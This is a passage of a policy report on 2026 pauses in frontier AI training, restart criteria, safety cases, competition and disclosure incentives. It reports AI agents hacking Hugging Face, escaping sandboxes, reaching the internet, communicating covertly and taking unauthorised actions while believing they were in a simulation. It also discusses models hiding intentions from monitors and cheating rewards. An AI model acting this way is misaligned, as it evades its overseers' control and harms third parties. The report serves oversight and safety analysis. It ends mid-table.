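OpenAI also did not extend the repairs to the rest of the company in time. It published its account on the day it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during hacking tests, which lacked the kind of monitoring OpenAI had just built for the long-running model.

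### OpenAI's training pause in August

The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August mainly stopped training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had explained earlier that month that Astra had not taken part in the attack, so the second reason concerned capability, not misalignment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, even if the company does not plan to release it.

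OpenAI was less clear about the attack's influence. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's own post lists the attack first among the developments that made the work more urgent.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest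 planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

During the pause, engineers isolated risky work more strictly, so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. They also removed shared services that agents might exploit. Researchers improved the reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour and trained the AI models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. The company also expanded its monitoring.

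OpenAI resumed work in stages, as each part met the new security standard. It moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, which makes sense because a general stop also delays the research needed to fix the problem. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting. For the largest run, OpenAI used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards, but the August post gives no pass mark for these checks.

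### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. It disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In these environments, a model practises tasks for reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the training pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

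Anthropic found that the model initially believed it was in a simulation and kept believing this after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet, which the company called "motivated reasoning". This case reverses the usual concern about evaluation awareness, because the belief that nothing was real may have made harmful actions seem acceptable. A developer could respond by training models to treat every environment as real, but would then have to check whether they had learned to do so or only to stop mentioning simulations.

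The company built a system that examines a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Part of the repair began well before the pause, when the company started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents, but Nolan's report mentions no test that the models had to pass before training resumed.

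Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### OpenAI's September pause

After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped both training and internal deployment. In a passage quoted by The Tribune from *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the company says it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

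News reports differ on what caused the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September. That would be 29 days before the restart, so it is probably a mistake for 20 September. An article on the Greek site InfoCom about OpenAI's later superintelligence proposals cites a TechCrunch account linking the pause to a series of incidents, including the September escape. In November, OpenAI described the pause's purpose more generally as safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

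If a single configuration error triggered the pause, engineers could fix it by closing the gap, but if the trigger was a series of escapes, they also needed to address the models' tendency to look for gaps.

OpenAI's published restart test dealt mainly with gaps in containment. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems, and some succeeded, escaping their sandboxes, moving between systems, reaching the live internet and finding ways to communicate when they should have been isolated from one another. Some of the weaknesses were in open-source software that many other companies also use. OpenAI fixed the problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access from frontier training. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that would take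 more effort.

The test was much more demanding than replaying old failures, because the agents could find weaknesses nobody had thought of. But no outsider had confirmed the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI published its evidence 22 days after resuming training, so outsiders could not use it to challenge the decision beforehand.

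OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. The company told the Wall Street Journal that Astra was not one of the models whose training had stopped, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Pause | Deployment | Training | Length | Check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use stopped | Continued for the repair | Not published | Replay of past failures with new safeguards |
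| OpenAI, August | Some internal use stopped | Reinforcement learning stopped on upcoming models | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Security review of each workload; smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests stopped | Higher-risk environments stopped | Several weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tool use stopped | Stopped for the most capable models | 11 days | AI agents tried to escape |

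### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, two days before it restarted, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making frontier training safer, with safety cases as the long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well, including training. A safety case must explain why test results make serious harm unlikely, while a checklist only records which tests the developer ran, so a safety case makes gaps in the developer's reasoning easier to find.

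OpenAI's proposal covers reinforcement learning and combines three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

- **Alignment training.** Developers check the training data, using AI agents and people, to avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. They also track how often the model recognises tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
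- **Containment.** Engineers test the sandboxes and the surrounding systems by having versions of the model from the same training run attack them.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor looks for misaligned acts, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. The developer stores agents' records so that nobody can alter them later. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so training doesn't teach it to make that reasoning look innocent.

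Together these could support a simple argument that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, that the barriers will probably stop it if it does, and that the monitor will probably catch it in time if the barriers fail. If each protection fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if one flaw in a shared system disables the barriers and the monitor together 5% of the time, the combined risk is at least 0.5%, five times as high. The weakness that METR and Redwood found, which could hide agents' actions from monitoring, is a reason to take such shared failures seriously. A good safety case therefore has to show both how strong each protection is and that the protections are separate.

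A safety case for training also has to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can test earlier versions during the run, but each gain in ability may bring behaviour that the original argument did not cover. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case still provides a clear rule for pausing if the developer keeps it up to date. When evidence contradicts one of its claims, such as that models cannot reach the internet, training stops until the developer has repaired the argument.

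The September guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, so they would not have applied to the staff use that exposed the faults in OpenAI's long-running model. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. thezvi was unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

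### Who approves the restart

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this worked in trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product was responsible. An independent safety board investigated and could recommend restarting the trial, restarting it slowly with more tests, or keeping it stopped. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation. The process could be cumbersome. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials.

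AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to redeploy a paused system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people who decide are therefore responsible for the company's commercial results as well as its safety. However, they also know the systems best, and an outside board would need time to learn them, which could make an 11-day pause much longer.

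Developers could limit the delay by having outsiders review only the riskiest restarts. Resuming a small training run in a sealed environment is much less risky than returning a model to millions of users. The toolkit of O'Brien and colleagues includes a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not report making the restart depend on outside approval in any of the four pauses above.

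### Has the cause gone, or only the symptom?

The hardest part of deciding whether to restart is interpreting a good test result. If a developer trains its model to behave well in 20 situations where it had misbehaved, and the model then passes tests on all 20, it may have learned to respect restrictions in general or only to recognise situations like those. O'Brien and colleagues raise the related problem that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them.

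A better test uses failures that the developer kept out of the repair. The developer could train on 10 of the situations and save the other 10 for the final check. A model that passes only the first 10 has learned only those examples. Each situation also needs several runs, because misbehaviour doesn't recur every time, as OpenAI noted about its own replay. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in 20% of runs, it has about an 11% chance of passing all 10 saved situations when each is run once. With five runs of each, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

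A successful retest shows only that the repair works for faults similar to those already found. Researchers can look for the cause more directly by checking whether the model's internal activity linked to breaking rules has declined along with the behaviour. If the behaviour improves but the internal activity doesn't decline, the model may have learned to follow the rules only when it expects someone to notice violations.

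The 2026 incidents suggest that developers often fixed the symptom before the cause. OpenAI's long-running model, the agents in the July tests and the research model in September all got past the barriers meant to contain them, the last after the August repairs. The models and environments differed, so the incidents don't prove that any particular repair failed, but they are similar enough to suggest a common cause. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both identified reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. A model can learn there that cheating earns rewards, and closing an escape route does not remove that incentive.

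Defenders of an early restart can reply that no developer will ever prove that a cause is gone, and that monitoring handles any misalignment that remains. The September escape supports this argument. The repairs had not prevented it, but OpenAI stopped the run within hours, whereas in July that took more than a week. If a developer can stop every recurrence that quickly, it can tolerate some remaining misalignment, at least in a closed research environment.

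A fall in alerts after a repair is a reliable measure of the fall in misbehaviour only if the repair has not made the monitor less effective. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, staff run 2,000 sessions a day and the monitor catches half of the misaligned acts. That produces one correct alert a day. Retraining then reduces misbehaviour to 1 in 10,000 sessions but also teaches the model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, so the monitor catches only 5% of the acts that remain. Correct alerts fall to one every 100 days, and staff see what looks like a hundredfold improvement when misbehaviour has fallen only tenfold.

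Developers need to retest the monitor after each repair, using examples of misbehaviour that isn't stated in the model's output. OpenAI now tests models during training and before deployment for what it calls monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitorability has declined since the pause began, a low number of alerts is weak evidence for restarting deployment.

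The length of a pause also limits how much evidence a developer can collect. To show with 95% confidence that misbehaviour has fallen below 1 in 10,000 sessions, using a monitor that catches half of it, a developer needs about 60,000 sessions without a correct alert. At 2,000 sessions a day this takes 30 days, nearly three times as long as OpenAI's September pause. After a short pause, the developer has to treat the first weeks of renewed use as part of the test, with access still limited and someone ready to stop the model again.

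## How pauses change development and competition

A longer pause gives a developer more evidence that a repair has worked, but it also gives competitors more time. The sixth premise assumes that competitors' reactions do not cancel the benefit of the pause. Whether that is true depends on the time the developer loses, the progress its rivals make, and the safety work its staff do during the pause.

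Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its closest rival and stops all work on capabilities for 42 days. Its lead shrinks to 48 days if the rival carries on, but stays at 90 days if the rival stops for the same period, although both companies then reach their next models later. How much safety research the pause adds depends on what the staff do. Fifty researchers who switch from capabilities to safety for those six weeks, working five days a week, add 1,500 working days, but they add none if they spend the time preparing the next training run.

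A pause can also delay the developer by less time than the pause lasts. While a training run is on hold, researchers can still improve its data and methods, so the run may produce a better model than it would have without the pause.

### When only the release stops

A pause in release costs the developer sales, but it doesn't have to slow research. Staff can keep training new models and use the unreleased one to write code and run experiments. They may have more computing power for this work, because the company isn't running the new model for millions of customers. The longer the pause lasts, the further the public models fall behind the internal ones.

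Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. The public first got a model of the same class, Fable 5, 105 days later, on 9 June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through this restraint. The lost lead was mainly in the market, since Anthropic could use the model in its own research throughout.

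By autumn Anthropic had several more unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the historical rate. People who see only the public models therefore underestimate how fast the company is progressing.

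Pausing only the release of a misaligned model has two weaknesses. Outsiders cannot find faults in a model they cannot use. The developer may also be using the model to build its successor, which could inherit the fault or arrive before anyone has understood the fault. To prevent the second problem, a pause has to cover the model's use in research as well as its release.

### What Anthropic announced in November

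On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

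The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable, but this wait does not apply to work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that the company may lengthen, and he wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

None of this was a response to detected misalignment. Anthropic says no incident prompted the training delay, and the hold on releases concerns misuse.

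The company used the time for safety work, finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is a poor measure of the benefit, since one serious flaw could matter more than 18,000 minor ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because they can continue after training starts.

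Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to start. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. METR's embedded team could probably verify the start date, but the public would have to rely on its word.

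It is also unclear how much the delay will cost Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. But its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic also had new products to sell, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

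### How fast the field was moving

The best outside evidence on the pace of research inside a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and still ran the research themselves.

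The estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

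Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

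Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models, although The Indian Express reported that Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google claims that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors.

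These releases show that Google was still releasing models while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. They do not show that Google took advantage of the delay, because all four came before the announcement of 30 November and companies plan launches well in advance.

### What a waiting period costs

A wait of 14 days delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the older models. In W days at the old pace, they do as much as they would have done in W·(old pace/new pace) days with the new model's help. The delay is therefore

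W·(1 − old pace/new pace) days.

The table compares Anthropic's 14 days with 75 days, the midpoint of the range that Amodei wants written into law. A pace of 1 is the historical rate.

| Effect of the new model on research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pace rises from 1.8 to 2.0 | 1.4 days | 7.5 days |
| Pace doubles | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| Pace rises tenfold | 12.6 days | 67.5 days |

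A waiting period delays research very little if the new model barely helps with it, but by nearly the full length of the wait if the model transforms it. The период of waiting therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, and a legislature could set one without first settling how fast that will be. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

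The first row is probably closest to the present situation. If the pace is now 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Even if Anthropic's researchers had to work without any AI, a 14-day wait would delay them by only about 5 days and a 75-day wait by about 28. A wait that withholds only the newest model would delay them less.

The effect grows when new models arrive in quick succession. The training dates in METR's report suggest that Anthropic finished a model about every five or six weeks. If a model that advanced the frontier arrived every 37.5 days, a 75-day wait would keep researchers two models behind. If each model raised the pace as in the first row, research would run about 19% slower than with the newest model, compared with 4% under a 14-day wait. If each model doubled the pace, research would run 75% slower under the 75-day wait and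 19% slower under the 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so six waits would gain 84 days. He calls this optimistic, and under the formula it is, because the waits would gain the full 84 days only if research stopped during each one. If each generation doubled the pace of research, six 14-day waits would gain only 42 days, while six 75-day waits would gain 225.

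The formula assumes that researchers obey the wait and cannot plan around it, but they could save the tasks best suited to the new model until the wait ends. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. If the new model rewrites software that runs both safety and capability experiments, both become faster. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins.

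### A burst of progress afterwards

New chips keep arriving during a pause, and researchers keep having ideas. Critics argue that progress will therefore come in a burst when the pause ends. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more computing power. The resulting model might be stronger than the one the developer would have trained without the pause, so the developer would recover some of the lost time.

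For short pauses, this is a reason to expect less delay, but it does not make the pause harmful. The developer would have received the same chips anyway, and it keeps the security fixes and alignment research done during the pause. A 17% increase in computing power is also unlikely to make the next model very different from the one the developer planned.

A long pause is riskier. After a year, the same developer would have four times the computing power, and its next model could be a much larger step than it had prepared for in its tests. Misalignment that appears only in more capable models might then emerge all at once. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the size of its first run after a pause and then scaling up in stages, testing at each stage, though it will be tempted to skip those stages if its rivals never paused.

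### Ground lost by careful developers

Anthropic raised this objection in June 2026. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* ("Anthropic, the creator of Claude, called for slowing AI development") quotes an article by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of The Anthropic Institute. They thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warned that it could make everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. The lead condition in Anthropic's scaling policy reflects the same concern.

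A six-week halt would use up nearly half of a 90-day lead. A 75-day wait that sets a developer back only 7.5 days would use up a twelfth. But if each new model doubled the pace of research, the third such wait would more than eliminate the lead. A developer that waits alone therefore loses the most ground when waiting does the most good. This may explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself while Amodei asked for 60 to 90 days for everyone. Häggström finds the difference indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

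Rivals may gain less ground than the length of the pause suggests, because they learn from the leader. In defending the redactions, McCandlish assumes that information from Anthropic can speed up others. If so, a leader that slows down also gives its rivals less to copy. They could still make their own discoveries, so the leader would lose some of its lead.

Another reply is about whether a company needs to be in the lead to improve other companies' safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which one company's safety practices put pressure on others to match them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that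 being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. thezvi replies that this weakens the case for staying in front, since a company could still encourage better practices from second place.

Most of the evidence that this kind of influence works is Amodei's own account. Still, a company that drops from first place to a close second probably keeps most of its recruits, customers and influence, while one that falls years behind would lose much of its influence and the chance to study the most dangerous models directly. The reply is therefore persuasive for pauses of weeks or months, but much less so for an indefinite stop by one developer.

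A legal wait would avoid most of the problem by applying to every developer, but if it covered only models that advance the frontier, it could penalise developers for being first. For example, the leader might finish a model on day 0 and have to wait until day 75 to use it in research. A rival that matched that model on day 60 could use its own at once, 15 days before the leader, because it would no longer count as an advance. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the same wait for every model above a fixed level of capability.

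### China and open models

Freedom Bunker argues that a law binding only American companies could give Chinese developers time to catch up. It notes that Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. On one index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing two months earlier. American customers also have a financial reason to switch, since Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper.

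Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most. Both he and Freedom Bunker could be right, because the index compares released models and leaves out what American companies use internally. A hold on releases makes China appear closer than it is. It may also slow Chinese developers slightly, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot access.

If the United States' lead is only 180 days, a wait that sets it back 7.5 days uses up 4% of that lead, and a six-week halt in all capability research uses up 23%. The country would keep most of its lead after either one, but not after a long series of them. Five waits of 37.5 days each would use up the whole lead.

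Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, especially controls on chip exports, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Even if they are wrong about the lead, the objection is weaker when a pause responds to misalignment, because a government that fears a rival's AI gains little from having a more capable model first if it can't control that model.

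Open models also weaken pauses, because a customer who loses access to a paused model may download an open one and run it where no developer is monitoring it. If the open model has a similar fault, the pause has moved the risk to where it is harder to detect. A good fallback from the developer would reduce this effect if customers found it useful enough to stay.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what other countries do, so Thezvi wants him to state whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, the disagreement is mainly about coordination and verification. If he wouldn't, a treaty with China would not change his mind, and the argument has to be about the evidence that developers can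 control the systems they are building.

### Coordinated pausing

If all developers stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. Alaga and Schuett set out how this could work in five steps.

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
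3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

The developer could announce the failure publicly, tell its rivals directly or tell an auditor, who would inform them. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for failure because the response is so disruptive, but they don't specify the threshold. They also repeat advice that developers plan for pauses by having other projects ready for computers that would otherwise sit idle and by not promising release dates. Such planning would remove some of the pressure to restart too early.

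They consider four versions, which differ mainly in what makes developers comply.

| Version | Why developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it or avoid testing |
| Mutual agreement | They have promised one another | It may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Their contracts with the auditor require it | The auditor needs deep access to every company |
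| Legal duty | The law requires it | It needs legislation and stops at the border |

Antitrust law is an obstacle to joint pauses because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Such agreements usually protect profits at customers' expense, and a joint decision to hold back better models could look the same, whatever its motive. Some people already suspect this. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September essay by telling AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

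The voluntary version carries the least antitrust risk if each company decides independently, but it also gives companies the least assurance that the others will stop. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third-party auditor could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and learn only that another company's model had failed. A court might still treat matching contracts as one agreement among competitors, so a law that requires the pause is the safest basis.

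The pauses of summer 2026 were closest to the voluntary version. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training within weeks of each other, but each did so after incidents involving its own models, and neither had promised to stop if the other company had an incident.

### How a misalignment trigger would differ

Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme for dangerous capabilities, but they count power-seeking as one of these. They describe it as active efforts by a model to gain power in ways its developers did not intend, which is a form of misalignment as defined in this report.

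When a dangerous capability triggers a pause, other developers have an obvious reason to stop too. If one model can help design a weapon, another of similar size and training probably can as well. Misalignment may come from something particular to one company, such as a faulty reward in training, and a rival's equally capable model could be free of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both traced misbehaviour in 2026 to reinforcement learning environments, so some causes are shared. A scheme for misalignment pauses should therefore define "similar" models mainly by how developers trained them and less by their size.

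The two triggers also need different evidence. One clear success on a capability test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. For misalignment, developers need to know how often and in what circumstances a model misbehaves, which tests alone may not reveal. A misalignment trigger would have to accept monitoring alerts and confirmed incidents as well as failed tests, and specify how strong that evidence must be.

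The conditions for restarting also differ between pauses for dangerous capabilities and pauses for misalignment. A developer can make a dangerous capability safer by restricting who uses it, without changing the model. A misaligned model has to be repaired, or contained well enough to make the fault tolerable. Other developers would have to show that their models don't have the same fault or that their safeguards can contain it.

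A coordinated scheme could also discourage developers from looking for misalignment. The company that monitors most carefully will report the most faults and cause the most pauses, including its own. If every report paused the whole industry, competitors would press that company to report less. Careless developers, who find little, would pause mainly because of other companies' findings and might see the scheme as a burden imposed by a rival.

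When one developer finds a fault, the others could lose less time by checking their own models first and pausing only those that share it. Suppose there are five developers, each makes one serious finding a year, and each finding leads to a two-week pause. If everyone stops every time, each developer loses ten weeks a year. If they check first, and each has a one in five chance of sharing another's fault, each loses two weeks for its own finding and an average of 1.6 weeks for the other four, or 3.6 weeks in all.

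Faulty models keep running during the checks, so this approach works only for harms that develop slowly enough for the checks to finish. It also rewards careless searching, because a company that finds nothing can carry on. A misalignment scheme therefore needs a shared auditor more than a capability scheme does, and the auditor must be able to run the checks itself.

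## How pauses change regulation, disclosure and international cooperation

A developer can have reasons to search carelessly for misalignment even when it has no agreement with its rivals. If every serious finding leads to a costly pause, the developer can avoid pausing by testing less, monitoring less or not disclosing what it finds. Governments can weaken this incentive, though a badly designed rule can strengthen it.

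### The incentive to look less

Suppose a developer finds a serious fault, and pausing to repair it will cost C. If the developer hides the finding, there is a probability d that it comes out anyway, through a victim, an employee or an auditor. The developer then has to pause after all and also pays a penalty P. Considering only these costs, it gains by reporting when

C < d·(C + P)

If C is $1 billion, as in the earlier examples, and the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $9 billion. The last column of the table assumes that a regulator imposes a pause three times as long and three times as costly if the developer hid the fault.

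| Chance of exposure (d) | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if hiding the fault triples the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | None |

Current fines are much smaller. California's maximum of $1 million per violation hardly changes the result. For a company with revenue of $26 billion, the maximum EU fine is $780 million, which would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of exposure exceeded 56%. Lawsuits, lost customers and resignations also discourage concealment, but a legislature can't set how large those losses are.

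Penalizing concealment can discourage developers from looking for faults, because a developer who never looked has nothing to conceal. Fining developers for the faults themselves can have the same effect, because finding a fault could then lead to a fine.

### Rewarding developers for looking

Mandatory testing is the most direct remedy for developers not knowing about misalignment, because they no longer choose whether to look for it. But a company can follow the rule without searching hard. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. A regulator therefore has to check whether the developer ran the tests and how well those tests find faults, for example by planting faults for them to detect.

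Protected disclosure makes reporting a fault less risky for developers. A developer that finds a fault, reports it promptly and stops the model could receive confidential treatment and a shorter pause, with no fine for the fault. This protection should not extend to harm the model has already done. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they comply with safety law, and thezvi agrees. But if injured people can use a company's own report against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to write less down. A law could keep the report out of court while letting claimants prove the harm with other evidence.

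Whistleblower rules raise the chance of exposure, and in the formula, doubling that chance from 10% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty from $9 billion to $4 billion. Employees are also the most likely to report a fault that has not hurt anyone yet. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports on 12 launches, went public with his concerns only when he resigned, in an essay quoted by thezvi. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time. Whatever the grounds for those dismissals, employees who are unsure of their protection may wait until they leave, when they no longer have access to the evidence. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but a model quietly getting around a restriction may not look like one.

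Robinson thinks rules are not enough. He wants AI companies to hire people who have kept aircraft and nuclear plants safe, and he never met a colleague with that background in three and a half years at OpenAI. This matters for detection because a law that requires companies to look for misalignment can't easily make the people looking curious.

The disclosures of 2026 only partly support the argument that developers will hide what they find. OpenAI published six cases from training and evaluation that outsiders might never have discovered, and it spent more on monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. However, the most serious disclosures involved outside organisations that could have found the intrusions themselves, and Anthropic published its breaches only after OpenAI had published its own. Companies were most open about serious incidents when exposure was likely, as the formula predicts,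 although nobody can count the findings that stayed secret.

Congress could soon change companies' incentives to disclose safety incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats plan to examine how AI companies make these disclosures. If hearings mainly punish the companies that disclosed the most, other developers will disclose less.

### How outsiders could verify a pause

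An announced pause can be as hard to check as an unreported fault. The public has only Anthropic's word for the dates of its postponed training run. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait, since Anthropic has not said that anyone logs which jobs use the new model.

How difficult verification is depends on what stops.

| Claim | What outsiders can see | Records that would settle it |
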